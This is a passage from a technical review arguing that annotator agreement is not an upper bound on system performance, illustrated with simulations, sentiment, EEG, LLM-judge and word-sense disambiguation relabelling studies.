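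In practice we have to estimate p from a few labels, which makes the task look easier than it is. If 80 percent of annotators would mark a word, the lowest possible error on it is 20 percent. But three annotators will be unanimous with probability 0.52, giving an estimated error of zero, and will otherwise split two to one, giving an estimate of one third. The average estimate is 16 percent, so the estimated ceiling is 84 percent instead of 80.

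Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove that the estimate errs in this direction on average and that the bias shrinks faster when few items have labels that are close to evenly split. For a set of 10,000 small photographs sorted into two classes, with about 50 labels each, they show that the bias is at most 0.28 percentage points, compared with 55.7 under the earlier guarantee.

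Extra labels can still mislead if the new annotators had a different task from the original ones. In the same photograph set, CIFAR-10, the original labels came from searches for full-sized images, while the annotators who later supplied the 50 labels saw 32-by-32-pixel versions. They disagreed more, and the resulting estimate of the lowest possible error was higher than the actual error of an existing image classifier. For metaphor, this rules out estimating the ceiling from people who label words by intuition, without the dictionaries and rules that the Amsterdam analysts used.

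A system's own probabilities are not a safe substitute either, even if they are calibrated, meaning that 30 percent of the words given a probability of 30 percent are metaphors. A program that gives every word in a text the average metaphor rate of 14 percent is perfectly calibrated. From its probabilities, one would conclude that no system could get below 14 percent error. Ushio and colleagues show that isotonic calibration, which adjusts the probabilities without changing their order, gives the correct limit with enough data if the original probabilities rank the items correctly.

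The Amsterdam corpus has one agreed label per word, so none of these averages can be computed from its gold labels. The obvious source would be the 6,659 words that four analysts labelled independently in the reliability tests.

#### Estimates from about three labels per item

Most datasets have closer to three labels per item than 50. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, examined what can be concluded from so few labels, mainly using GoEmotions, a set of texts each labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people.

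One approach goes through entropy, H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when everyone gives the same label and 1 when two labels are equally popular. Fano's inequality turns entropy into a minimum error rate e for a task with K labels:

H ≤ h(e) + e log₂(K − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a split between e and 1 − e. With two labels this is the same limit as before. A split of 80 to 20 has an entropy of 0.72, which implies an error of at least 20 percent. With more labels the inequality is usually looser. If a third label is available that nobody chooses, the same entropy guarantees an error of only 14 percent. Inoshita therefore uses 1 − max p(y) as the main limit and reports the entropy version alongside it.

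Correcting for the small number of labels makes a large difference to the estimated limit. With seven groups of emotions, the uncorrected estimate of the lowest possible error was 25.8 percent, and an estimator designed for small samples gave 39.1 percent. The classifier's error was 38.8 percent, which is 13 points above the first estimate but slightly below the second.

Inoshita also tried to separate ambiguity from carelessness by assuming that each annotator sometimes answers at random. To avoid circular reasoning, Inoshita used one group of annotators to set the ceiling and another to score the classifier. Depending on the combination of methods, between 38 and 103 percent of the classifier's errors counted as unavoidable. Inoshita treats a figure above 100 as a sign of a problem with the estimate or the test. After Inoshita varied the settings further, the only claim that held throughout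 was that at least about 33 percent of the errors were unavoidable.

These figures apply to scores against one randomly chosen annotator. Inoshita distinguishes them from scores against a majority vote, which have a different ceiling. Mixing the two would repeat one of the problems with the claim about BasicBERT.

#### Simulation, rechecking and correlations

When a metric has no convenient formula, researchers can simulate annotators. Foley (2018) did this in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, using 343 web pages that people had rated by how controversial their topics were. The metric was AUC, the probability that a system ranks a random positive page above a random negative one. Six ways of modelling the same disagreements gave median scores from 0.64 to 0.89. The best published system scored 0.856, and Foley concluded that the dataset could no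 longer show progress.

That conclusion depends on the choice of model. It also treats a simulated person's score as the limit, although the best fixed answer can score higher than a person whose answers vary. Simulating the ceiling would require scoring the best fixed answers against the simulated labels.

Rechecking the gold labels avoids the need to model disagreement. In *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a telephone speaker has finished a turn, one listener checked 197 clips and found 99.3 percent of the labels correct where two sources of labels had agreed, and 93.5 percent where they had not. Weighted by the size of the two groups, label accuracy was 97.1 percent, 11 points above the best model's score of 86.1. Three of the listener's 197 checks turned out to be wrong. A perfect model would score about 97 percent against these labels, though one that had learned their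 regular mistakes could score higher.

For ratings on a scale, researchers often score a system by its correlation with people's average rating. Here the ceiling is the square root of the reliability, which is the share of the variation in the average ratings that reflects real differences between items. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, calculated it for 494 street photographs that people had rated for how safe they would feel there. They proceeded as follows:

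1. They divided each photograph's raters at random into two halves and correlated the halves' average ratings. Over 2,000 divisions, the mean correlation r was 0.356.
2. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), corrects for each half having only half the raters. It gave a reliability of 0.525 for the full averages.
3. They took the square root as the ceiling. The paper prints 0.737, but the square root of 0.525 is 0.725.

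Their system's correlation with the average ratings was 0.262, a little over a third of either figure. Agreement between the two halves of the raters was 0.356, also far below the ceiling, so using it as the limit would have cut the ceiling in half. Parkinson and colleagues estimate that twenty ratings per photograph would raise the ceiling to 0.87 without any change to the system.

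## Systems that score above annotator agreement

If annotator agreement is only the lower end of the range for the ceiling on benchmark scores, some systems should score above it, and researchers have reported such systems since at least 1998. Many papers still treat agreement as an upper bound, an idea that seems to come from a more modest claim about measurement.

### A limit on what a test can measure

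In *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) estimated the range of scores to expect from programs that decide, for example, whether "sentence" means a punishment or a string of words. Their lower bound was the score of a program that ignores the context and always picks a word's most common sense, which is right about 75 percent of the time for ambiguous words. For the upper bound, they assumed that the reliability of human judges limits "our ability to measure performance".

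In an earlier experiment by Julia Jorgensen, nine people sorted sentences containing common nouns by the sense of the noun, and they agreed only 68 percent of the time. Gale and colleagues concluded that it would be hard to show, on such a task, that any program beat the 75 percent baseline, but not that no program could score above 68 percent. They looked for an easier task, and asked five judges whether two lines from an encyclopedia used a word in the same sense. The average agreement was 96.8 percent, which left enough room above the baseline to tell better programs from worse ones.

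That 96.8 percent compares each judge with the majority of the five. The counts in the paper imply that pairs of judges agreed on about 94 percent of items. Two judges matched the majority on all 82 items, so even in this experiment some individuals scored above pairwise agreement, though their own votes counted toward that majority.

Gale and colleagues also mentioned programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. These programs already scored close to 95 percent, the rate at which human judges agreed, and Gale and colleagues took this as a reason to design better tests.

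Resnik and Lin (2010), in the handbook chapter *Evaluation of NLP Systems*, quote this work and repeat that agreement limits "our ability to measure automated performance". But in the same paragraph they question whether a program could match human sense labels 95 percent of the time if people match each other only 75 percent. They write that this is why researchers generally view human agreement as the upper bound on automatic performance.

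There is good reason to doubt the 95 percent figure, at least for a test against one person's labels. If two annotators agree 75 percent of the time, a system that always gives the most popular answer can match one annotator at most 87 percent of the time, by the same square-root argument that limits F1. The ceiling could still be well above 75 percent.

The claim about measurement is sound if we take it to mean that unreliable labels blur comparisons. Suppose that a fifth of the gold labels on a yes-or-no test are wrong at random. A system that is right with probability s then matches the gold label with probability

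0.8s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 0.6s.

A real difference of five points between two systems therefore appears as three points, and detecting it takes nearly three times as many test items. Differences shrink this way at every level of performance, not only near annotator agreement.

Scoring above annotator agreement means little when that agreement is very low. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) had a non-expert, a professional annotation team and five language models label the outcomes of scientific questions in astronomy, using labels such as "answered" and "not addressed". The non-expert's kappa with the professional team was 0.17, and the models' kappas with the team ranged from 0.17 to 0.26, so every model did at least as well as the non-expert. But these kappas are all too low to treat anyone's labels as a reliable standard. The two most advanced models agreed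 with each other much more, with a kappa of 0.60, but this may only reflect shared biases.

### The search for a source

In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the source of the stronger claim, that agreement limits performance itself. A language-processing researcher and a professional search service each searched for papers that make the claim and for the sources those papers cite. They found many papers that make the claim but no source that establishes it.

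Boguslav and Cohen list six statements of the claim. Two are the sentences about measurement from Gale and colleagues and from Resnik and Lin, so the list slightly overstates how many people made the stronger claim. Boguslav and Cohen also write that none of the six papers cited a source, but Resnik and Lin cite Gale and colleagues, who had only assumed the limit.

The search service then looked for counterexamples. It found about 100 papers that mention agreement close to F1, and removed those where agreement was higher than the system's score or where nobody discussed how the two were related. The remaining six papers described 20 systems that scored above agreement. Their tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, detecting heart attacks from patient records and recognising wrong word stress in German spoken by French speakers.

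| Systems | Median agreement | Median score | Median difference | Rank correlation of agreement and score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above agreement (20) | 0.750 | 0.836 | +0.079 | 0.81 |
| Below agreement | 0.765 | 0.587 | −0.166 | 0.65 |
| All | 0.750 | 0.638 | −0.138 | 0.51 |

The strong correlation between agreement and score does not rule out that the 20 cases are just noise, although Boguslav and Cohen argue that noise would not produce such a strong correlation. Suppose that every system's true score equaled its annotators' agreement, and that luck in the choice of test items pushed half of the systems slightly above it. Those systems' scores would still rise with agreement, since both are high on easy tasks and low on hard ones. The 20 systems also come from only six papers, and those from the same paper may share an agreement figure, so they are not 20 independent results.

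Comparing kappa with F1 is a further weakness. Boguslav and Cohen justify it by pointing to tasks such as finding names in text, where the two measures nearly coincide, but some of their cases are ordinary classification tasks, where the two measures can differ widely. If half of the items are positive, a kappa of 0.60 corresponds to an F1 of 0.80 between annotators. A system with an F1 of 0.75 would then seem to beat the annotators, even though their F1 is higher. One of the six papers reports precision instead of F1, and a system can often raise its precision by marking only the clearest cases.

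The deception study among the six is a different kind of counterexample. It used recordings from real trials, and the kappa between people judging whether a speaker was lying was between 0.01 and 0.20. Boguslav and Cohen note that people detect lies only slightly better than chance, which makes sense only if the correct answers came from a source other than those judgements. The system's success therefore shows that a program can detect lies better than people can, but not that it can match people's labels better than people match each other's.

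The best evidence in the collection comes from a 2015 competition on building timelines from clinical notes. A few systems scored above the agreement between annotators, and they also matched the adjudicator's labels, which served as the gold labels, better than individual annotators did.

One sound case is enough to disprove a universal limit, so the claim is still false despite these weaknesses. But because of them, we can't use the 20 systems to estimate how often systems score above annotator agreement, or by how much.

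Richie and colleagues found that the paper had only seven citations by March 2022, while new papers, university lectures and blog posts kept repeating the claim. They also describe a case where the claim may have cost money. In 2015, the creators of SimLex-999, a set of human ratings of how similar words are, argued that older word-rating sets could no longer guide progress because systems already matched annotator agreement on them. If agreement is not a ceiling, the older sets may still have been useful.

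Titov's lecture slides for a language-processing course at the University of Edinburgh still describe the agreement rate as an upper bound, or "human ceiling", on a system's accuracy. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) reports that human annotations established "a clear upper bound on achievable performance". One of the figures behind this statement is an agreement of 1.0 for the annotators' combined ranking, but that figure is 1.0 by construction and so places no limit on performance.

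### Two simulated annotators

Richie and colleagues avoided the problems of real datasets by simulating the annotators. In their simplest experiment, each item is a single number x, drawn from a bell curve centred on 0. An annotator gives it a positive label with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which is 50 percent when x is 0 and 73 percent when x is 1. The experiment then has four steps:

1. Both annotators independently label the same 100 test items.
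2. Each annotator labels a different half of 1,000 training items.
3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model suited to this kind of probability, learns from all 1,000 labels.
4. Richie and colleagues compare the model's answers on the test items with each annotator's labels, and the annotators' labels with each other.

Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappas were 0.35 and 0.16. Unlike Boguslav and Cohen's comparison, both of these use the same measure for the model's score and the annotators' agreement. The model scores higher because, unlike the annotators, it always gives the more likely answer.

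The two annotators follow the same rule, so the experiment also applies to one person who labels the test items twice. A system can therefore also score above an annotator's agreement with their own earlier labels.

Real annotators differ from each other, and real models lack some of the information that people use. A second set of simulations added these complications:

- **Bias:** one annotator leans towards positive labels and the other leans equally far towards negative ones.
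- **Consistency:** the annotators give the more likely answer more often than in the first experiment.
- **A missing variable:** the annotators also take a second number into account, which the model never sees. Its weight is 0, 0.25 or 0.5, compared with 1 for x.
- **A noisy model:** the model picks its answers at random according to its estimated probabilities, as the annotators do, instead of always choosing the more likely one.

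With three levels of each of the first three factors, and a model that is either noisy or not, there are 54 combinations. Richie and colleagues ran each one 400 times. The model's average score fell below the annotators' agreement in eight of them:

| Weight of the missing variable | Below agreement, ordinary model | Below agreement, noisy model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| 0.25 | 0 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
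| 0.5 | 1 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The ordinary model scored below annotator agreement only when the missing variable had its highest weight and the two annotators were very consistent and unbiased. In that case, the annotators agreed with each other by using information that the model lacked, and they made few random errors for the model to average out.

Differences between the annotators helped the model. If one annotator labels too many items positive and the other too few, a model trained on both learns something in between, so it is closer to each annotator than they are to each other. The model still scored above annotator agreement in a combination that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, with a small bias, a missing variable of weight 0.25 and a kappa of 0.61 between annotators.

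The 46 wins in 54 combinations don't show how often real systems score above annotator agreement, because Richie and colleagues chose the weights of the missing variable so that both outcomes would occur, and their model had the right mathematical form for the task. A metaphor detector has to work out from text what the Amsterdam analysts could look up in a dictionary. That may be one reason BasicBERT scores below 87.1 on covered words, which is what two analysts with a kappa of 0.85 would reach.

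Agreement still helps predict how well a system will do. Across the 100 repetitions of the first experiment, the annotators' agreement and the model's score correlated at 0.48. When an annotator happens to give the more likely answer on most test items, their labels match both the model's and the other annotator's more often. Real tasks also differ in clarity, and clearer tasks raise both agreement and scores. If most systems also lack information that annotators have, their scores will usually be lower than agreement and rise with it, which can make agreement look like a ceiling on scores.

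### Tweets that seemed to confirm the ceiling

Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016) set out to show that agreement is an upper bound. For *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, they collected more than 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages or language groups, which 83 native speakers and some further annotators for English had labelled as negative, neutral or positive. They also used several more specialised collections. Some texts had two labels, from which they calculated Krippendorff's alpha between annotators, and they used alpha to score their classifiers too:

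| Texts | Alpha between annotators | Alpha of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Italian Facebook comments | 0.673 | 0.562 |
| English tweets | 0.613 | 0.516 |
| Polish tweets | 0.571 | 0.536 |
| Tweets about the environment | 0.510 | 0.397 |
| Slovenian tweets | 0.485 | 0.459 |
| Bulgarian tweets | 0.367 | 0.378 |

Mozetič and colleagues added training tweets 10,000 at a time to see whether the classifiers had reached a limit. The Polish classifier stopped improving at about 150,000 tweets and the Slovenian one at 70,000, both slightly below annotator agreement. The English classifier was still improving when the labelled tweets ran out. Mozetič and colleagues concluded that agreement approximates an upper bound on performance and that labelling more tweets improves a classifier little once it is close to that bound.

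Mozetič and colleagues' own results include several exceptions to the limit set by annotator agreement. The Bulgarian classifier scored above agreement, and so did the German one with its first small training sets. On tweets about companies in the Dow Jones index, the classifier scored slightly above the agreement of 0.438. The Polish and Slovenian classifiers also scored above agreement when the researchers used a version of F1 instead of alpha.

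Mozetič and colleagues respond that agreement is a poor guide when alpha is below 0.4. That threshold would exclude the Bulgarian and German cases but not the others. For the Dow Jones tweets, they point out that relatively few had two labels, so the agreement figure was less certain. In a later period, when more tweets were labelled twice, agreement rose to 0.482.

The levelling-off may also have been due to the classifiers. Mozetič and colleagues compared six fairly simple classifiers that used only the text of the tweet, and most performed about equally well. Mozetič and colleagues expected that information about a tweet's author and context could bring "a major leap in quality", which would be hard to explain if the Polish and Slovenian classifiers had already reached the limit set by their labels.

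### Brain recordings with unusually consistent labels

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity. Researchers often test programs that classify EEGs as normal or abnormal on TUAB, a set of recordings from Temple University Hospital. Between 2017 and 2020, the best accuracy rose only from 85.4 to 89.8 percent. One team suggested that accuracy was limited to about 90 percent because experts in ordinary clinical work agree with each other at about that rate.

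Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues (2024) then reported 99.0 percent accuracy in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification*. Most earlier programs cut a recording into short windows, classified each window and averaged the results. An abnormal recording can contain many normal windows, so the average may hide a brief abnormality. Zhu and colleagues trained a second model to combine the window results, which raised the accuracy of one window classifier from 85.3 to 99.0 percent.

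They attribute the result to how TUAB was made. Its creators selected recordings partly for their relevance to the distinction between normal and abnormal. A panel then agreed on each label, and in a later version every label in the test set matches the clinicians' reports. Agreement between experts who work separately on ordinary recordings is weak evidence about labels made this way. A program can learn one panel's judgement even if other experts would disagree with it.

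A jump this large deserves some suspicion. When a classifier scores above an estimated ceiling, Inoshita takes this as a warning that the estimate was too low, that test labels leaked into training, or that the two figures came from different procedures, and never as evidence of superhuman performance. For TUAB, the way the labels were made is a good reason to think the estimate was too low. One caption in Zhu and colleagues' paper gives the number of recordings evaluated as 2,993, which is the whole set, including the training data. But they also report only two or three errors per run on the 276 test recordings, which also comes to about 99 percent accuracy.

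Zhu and colleagues also tested the method on AutoTUAB, a larger and more varied set of 26,504 recordings whose labels a program had extracted from clinicians' reports. The method was about 87 percent accurate. Experts agree on 82 to 88 percent of such recordings, so Zhu and colleagues believe this accuracy is close to the ceiling.

This inference had already failed for TUAB. If each report reflects one clinician's judgement, agreement of 82 to 88 percent is compatible with a ceiling as high as 90 to 94 percent. The true ceiling could be lower, because the program that read the reports may have added errors. We therefore can't tell from the AutoTUAB result whether better programs could improve on 87 percent.

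### Model judges compared with a group of people

Researchers now often use a language model to grade the output of other models, and compare its grades with human grades. The judge in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* gave images a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how well they matched a description. Its kappa with the majority of four annotators was 0.73, higher than the kappa between any two annotators.

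But a majority is easier to match than one person, and the paper also reports a fairer comparison. The judge's scores correlated at 0.698 with the average of all four annotators, while each annotator's scores correlated at between 0.587 and 0.657 with the average of the other three. The judge still had a small advantage because an average of four is more reliable than an average of three, which would explain about 0.02 of the difference by the Spearman–Brown formula. The rest is within the margin of error for 168 images, so the judge was about as good as the best of the four annotators.

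Even so, a judge can match a group of people better than its members match each other and still be wrong about which method is better. The study's judge was biased on a comparison that mattered, between different texts that an image generator could receive before drawing a picture. It scored images made from the benchmark's own description of the subject 0.38 points higher than images made from the generator's reasoning. Two annotators who scored the same conditions for 40 new prompts found a difference of 0.03. An earlier check on the first 168 images had found no sign of such a bias, but it could detect only biases of about 0.45 or more. The paper therefore claims only that the two texts work equally well.

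### Agreement with an average

For *SciFigQual-Bench*, Deng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had people rate figures from computer science papers on a scale from 1 to 10. At least three people rated each of the 1,200 figures in the test set, and their average rating was the gold score. The best automatic judge was within one point of this average for 93.4 percent of the figures, while two human raters were within one point of each other only 71.5 percent of the time.

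A program that ignores the figures and always answers 8.13, the average score for the whole test set, is within one point of the gold score 87.9 percent of the time. That is 16 percentage points more often than the human raters, so outscoring them on this measure does not show that the judge is much better than a person.

Suppose three people rate a figure 6, 8 and 10. No two of them are within one point of each other, but a guess of 8 matches their average exactly. Averaging cancels out much of the difference between strict and generous raters. Most published figures are also fairly good, so their averages cluster near 8, and a program can do well by guessing close to that number. Deng and colleagues warn that the two percentages measure different things.

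Comparing each rater with the average of the others helps, but it doesn't solve the problem:

| Who gives the score | What it is compared with | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Best automatic judge | Average of all raters | 0.418 |
| Constant answer of 8.13 | Average of all raters | 0.565 |
| A human rater | Average of the other raters | 0.70 |

The constant answer still has a smaller error than a person, even though it gives good and bad figures the same score. A strict rater may rank the figures correctly but score each one a point too low.

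A rank correlation ignores such differences in strictness and gives no credit for a constant answer. The best judge's rank correlation with the average ratings was 0.598, so it picked up real differences between figures. To test whether it does so better than a person, one would have to leave out each human rater in turn and calculate that rater's and the judge's rank correlations with the average of the remaining raters.

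## Word senses rescored against corrected labels

Correcting the labels and scoring the same answers again shows more directly how much scores depend on labels. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) did this in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* for word-sense disambiguation, the task of choosing which of a word's dictionary senses fits a sentence. Most of them work at Glite, which makes a dictionary for language learners, and some of their results depend on Glite's own grouping of senses.

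### A plateau near the supposed human limit

In this task, a system gets a sentence with one word marked and has to pick that word's sense from those listed in WordNet. The standard English test combines five older test sets and contains 7,253 marked words. Most systems learn the task from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people labelled 226,036 words with their senses.

For years the best published scores on this test stayed between about 79 and 83 percent, close to what many researchers took to be the human limit. According to Maru, Conia and colleagues (2022), in *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation*, papers often gave 80 percent as human performance because it was the highest recorded agreement between annotators. Bevilacqua and Navigli (2020), in *Breaking Through the 80% Glass Ceiling*, reported the first system to pass that figure on the combined test. A survey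 by Bevilacqua, Pasini and colleagues still describes 80 percent as a "glass ceiling set by the inter-annotator agreement".

Under the square-root argument, a system can score up to 89 percent against one annotator's labels when agreement is 80 percent. So that level of agreement did not explain the plateau. One possible explanation was the systems' own mistakes, some of which no person would make. In an example from Maru and colleagues, ESCHER, the best system of the time, took "wind" to mean moving air in a sentence about banks "battling against a strong wind" in the USA. Lacerra, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, blamed WordNet for dividing senses so finely that they are hard to tell apart. The labels might also be wrong.

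Maru and colleagues had one linguist check 5,523 of the test's labels. The linguist accepted 72.6 percent as they stood, added another acceptable sense to 9.4 percent and judged 8.0 percent wrong. WordNet had no suitable sense for 6.8 percent. The remaining 3.2 percent had technical faults, such as the wrong part of speech.

Maru and colleagues calculate that the linguist agreed with the labels 91.1 percent of the time, excluding the technical faults and the missing senses, and they propose this as a new estimate of human performance. It is probably too high, because the linguist seems to have judged labels already on the screen, which makes agreement easier. If the items with no suitable sense counted as disagreements, the figure would be 84.7 percent.

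The corrections raised ESCHER's score from 78.3 to 81.6 but left the ranking of the seven systems in the study unchanged.

### How three lexicographers revised the labels

Philippov and colleagues started from this corrected test, which has 4,917 items, and looked for errors that the linguist had missed or introduced. They proceeded in three steps:

1. **Flagging.** Eight variants of GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, answered every item. If at least six of them disputed the label, the item went to review. Other systems' answers helped only to grade how strong the case against the label was.
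2. **Review.** Three professional lexicographers, or dictionary editors, worked independently on the 363 flagged items. For each one they chose the best-fitting sense or declared that they could not answer. They did not know the existing label or which sense any model preferred.
3. **Decision.** If at least two lexicographers chose the same sense, it became the label. If at least two could not answer, or all three chose different senses, the researchers removed the item.

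| Outcome of the review | Items |
|---|---|
| All three chose the same sense | 124 |
| Two of the three chose the same sense | 183 |
| At least two could not answer (removed) | 27 |
| Three different answers (removed) | 29 |

Of the 307 items that stayed, 211 got a new label and 96 kept the old one. Removing 56 items left 4,861 in the test.

Some of the old labels were plainly wrong. In a sentence about American companies winning stakes in two of ten auctioned "fields", the old label was the sense for enclosed land cleared of trees, but all three lexicographers chose the sense that covers oil fields. Other corrections were much finer. For "the past week", they replaced the sense for a period of seven days starting on Sunday with the sense for any period of seven days.

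The corrections are also less certain than the oil fields example suggests. The three lexicographers were unanimous on only 124 items, so at least 87 of the 211 new labels were decided by a two-to-one vote. Three other lexicographers might have decided some of those differently.

### The same answers under three sets of labels

Philippov and colleagues then took each system's answers and scored them against the original labels, those of Maru and colleagues, and those of the lexicographers. All the scores cover the same 4,861 items, so the removals have no effect on the comparison:

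| System | Original labels | Maru and colleagues' labels | Lexicographers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.2 | 81.0 | 82.7 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| ESCHER | 77.7 | 80.8 | 81.4 |
| BEM | 76.6 | 79.3 | 79.7 |

The top four rows are general language models, and the other three are smaller systems trained on labelled senses. GPT-5.5 seemed to be wrong on 14.6 percent of the items under the original labels but on only 4.4 percent under the lexicographers' labels. About 70 percent of its apparent errors therefore disappeared without any change in its answers. For ConSeC the share was 17 percent. (Among the other systems in the study, one called SANDWiCH scored lower as the labels improved.)

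Some of this rise comes from examples where the linguist added a second acceptable sense rather than correcting a wrong label. A system gets full credit for either sense, so these additions could raise scores but not lower them.

The new labels also changed the order of the systems. GPT-4o-mini was behind ESCHER and BEM on the original labels and ahead of both on the corrected ones. Maru and colleagues found no such change, perhaps because six of their seven systems were built and trained in similar ways and so tended to make similar errors. A different language model ranks first on each set of labels, but the differences among the leading models are too small to mean much. Even the gap of 0.7 points between GPT-5.5 and Gemini on the final labels is not statistically significant once we adjust for the three comparisons among these models.

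### Why GPT-5.5 had little to lose

The corrections gave GPT-5.5 credit for 190 answers previously marked wrong and took credit away for five. Philippov and colleagues present this as a sign that the gains reflect real fixes to particular items, but the flagging step almost guarantees a lopsided count. A label could change only if at least six variants of GPT-5.5 disputed it, so GPT-5.5 was already losing credit on nearly every item that went to review.

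The same rule also favors GPT-5.5 when an old label is wrong and GPT-5.5 gives the same wrong answer. Nobody flags the item, so GPT-5.5 keeps its credit and another model that gave the right answer is still marked wrong. This may partly explain why GPT-5.5 gained the most from the lexicographers' labels, at 3.8 points, compared with 3.3 for Claude Fable 5 and 2.8 for Gemini.

Claude Fable 5's result is better evidence because Anthropic released the model after the flagging, so it cannot have influenced which labels went to review. It gained credit on 177 items and lost credit on 17, while ConSeC gained credit on 113 and lost it on 79. The lexicographers' decisions therefore favoured language models in general, with perhaps a small extra advantage for GPT-5.5.

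The review screen is another possible source of bias. To make long lists of senses easier to read, it highlighted those that an earlier annotation or the flagging systems had marked as plausible. The instructions warned that a highlight was not a hint, but Philippov and colleagues did not measure whether the highlights influenced choices. If the lexicographers had picked at random between the old label and GPT-5.5's answer, the majority would have chosen each about equally often. They chose GPT-5.5's answer for 190 of the disputed labels and kept the old label for 96, so the highlights alone can't explain the corrections. The highlights could still have changed the outcome of some close votes.

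One of the three lexicographers is also a co-author of the paper, but she could not decide any label alone because two lexicographers had to agree.

### Retraining the older systems on new labels

ConSeC, ESCHER and BEM gained little from better test labels. Philippov and colleagues suspected that the training labels had kept the three systems near 80 percent, so they had GPT-5.5 relabel all of SemCor for $866 and retrained the systems without changing anything else.

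| System | Original test labels, before | After | Maru and colleagues' labels, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7 | 81.1 | 77.2 | 83.3 |
| ESCHER | 79.6 | 82.4 | 79.3 | 84.8 |
| ConSeC | 81.6 | 84.1 | 82.3 | 87.6 |

(ConSeC starts lower here than in the rescoring on Maru and colleagues' labels because that version had extra training data.)

All three improved by 2.4 to 3.4 points even on the original test labels, which people had assigned long before GPT-5.5 existed. A second relabelling by Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, raised the same scores by 2.0 to 2.5 points.

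GPT-5.5's labels differed from SemCor's on 21.3 percent of the words. No lexicographer checked the new training labels, so this figure is not an error rate. Many of the differences are between senses that are almost the same, such as "place limits on" and "place restrictions on" for "restrict". About 30 percent of the verb labels changed, more than for any other part of speech.

Philippov and colleagues argue that the retrained systems can't merely be imitating GPT-5.5, because a system that had learned its quirks would do worse on the original human labels. But GPT-5.5 matches those labels better than ConSeC does, 85.4 percent against 81.8, so imitating GPT-5.5 should raise scores on them too. A single model may also label more consistently than a group of people, which would make its labels easier to learn even if they are no more correct.

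WordNet lists a word's senses roughly in order of frequency. The first sense accounted for 73.7 percent of SemCor's original labels and 68.1 percent after relabelling. The retrained systems did 11.7 to 17.6 points better on test words whose label was not the first sense, and 0.5 to 3.3 points worse on the others. Philippov and colleagues conclude that the human annotators had chosen the first sense too often.

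In the original test, 65.2 percent of the labels are the first sense, so the relabelled corpus also resembles the test more closely. Some of the gain may come from this closer match in sense frequencies. But if annotators did overuse the first sense, correcting their labels would produce the same match, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

Whichever explanation is right, the old designs scored higher with different training labels, so the plateau was not a limit set by human agreement. BEM's design also limited its score. Philippov and colleagues built a modern version, called Glite LENS, with a newer language model and more context around each word. On the original test labels, it beat BEM by 3.2 points when both were trained on the old labels and by 2.6 when both were trained on the new ones. Switching to both Glite LENS and the new training labels raised the score from 77.7 to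 83.6.

### When the right answer is not on the list

Relabelling can't repair an item whose correct sense is missing from WordNet. In one test sentence, the writer suggests that it would help "if our political leaders were mute, rather than eloquently 'concerned'". Here "mute" clearly means choosing to keep quiet, but Philippov and colleagues report that the only available sense was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness. The WordNet 3.0 entry reprinted by Infoplease has a second adjective sense, "expressed without speech", as in "a mute appeal". That sense doesn't fit either, because it describes an appeal or a curse rather than a person who chooses to keep quiet.

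All three lexicographers declined to answer rather than pick a wrong sense. A system that understood the sentence perfectly could have received credit only by guessing which wrong sense the annotators had chosen.

The lexicographers gave one of three reasons when they could not answer:

- **No sense applies.** At least one lexicographer gave this reason for 57 items, including "mute" and the "input" of "input field", for which WordNet lacked the computing sense.
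- **The list is inadequate.** This reason came up for 34 items. Many were parts of fixed phrases, such as "even" in "even as Chicago and other cities are moving", where no sense of "even" by itself gives the meaning.
- **The sentence is defective.** This applied to eight items. In one, a clumsy translation from French had Nicolas Sarkozy looking for "missing points of growth", and the original French had no word corresponding to "points".

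At least one lexicographer declined to answer on 77 of the 363 items. Only the 27 items with two or more refusals were removed from the test for this reason, about half a percent of the 4,917 items. The problem was larger in the original test, where Maru and colleagues' linguist found no suitable sense for 6.8 percent of the words. A system that always chose a correct sense where one existed would have been guaranteed credit on only about 93 percent of those items, even if every other label had been right.

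Removing such items makes the test fairer but also easier than the work people want these systems to do. Someone labeling the senses in a film's subtitles can't delete the words that WordNet doesn't cover. A useful system would have to notice when no listed sense fits, and this test doesn't measure that ability.

### Senses that experts cannot tell apart

Even where a suitable sense exists, experts often disagree about which one it is. All three lexicographers gave the same answer on only 35.5 percent of the 363 flagged items, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.537. They were unanimous 52.5 percent of the time on words with two listed senses, but only 27 percent on words with eight or more. These figures come from the hardest items in the test, so they don't measure how well the lexicographers would agree on the rest.

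Many of the disagreements are over small differences in meaning. In a report on a court ruling, two lexicographers took "evidence" to mean a basis for belief, and the third chose the legal sense, the means of establishing a fact at a trial. Both readings are reasonable. Another disagreement was over whether "says" meant speaking aloud or stating an opinion, and it was unclear from the text whether the quotation had been spoken or written.

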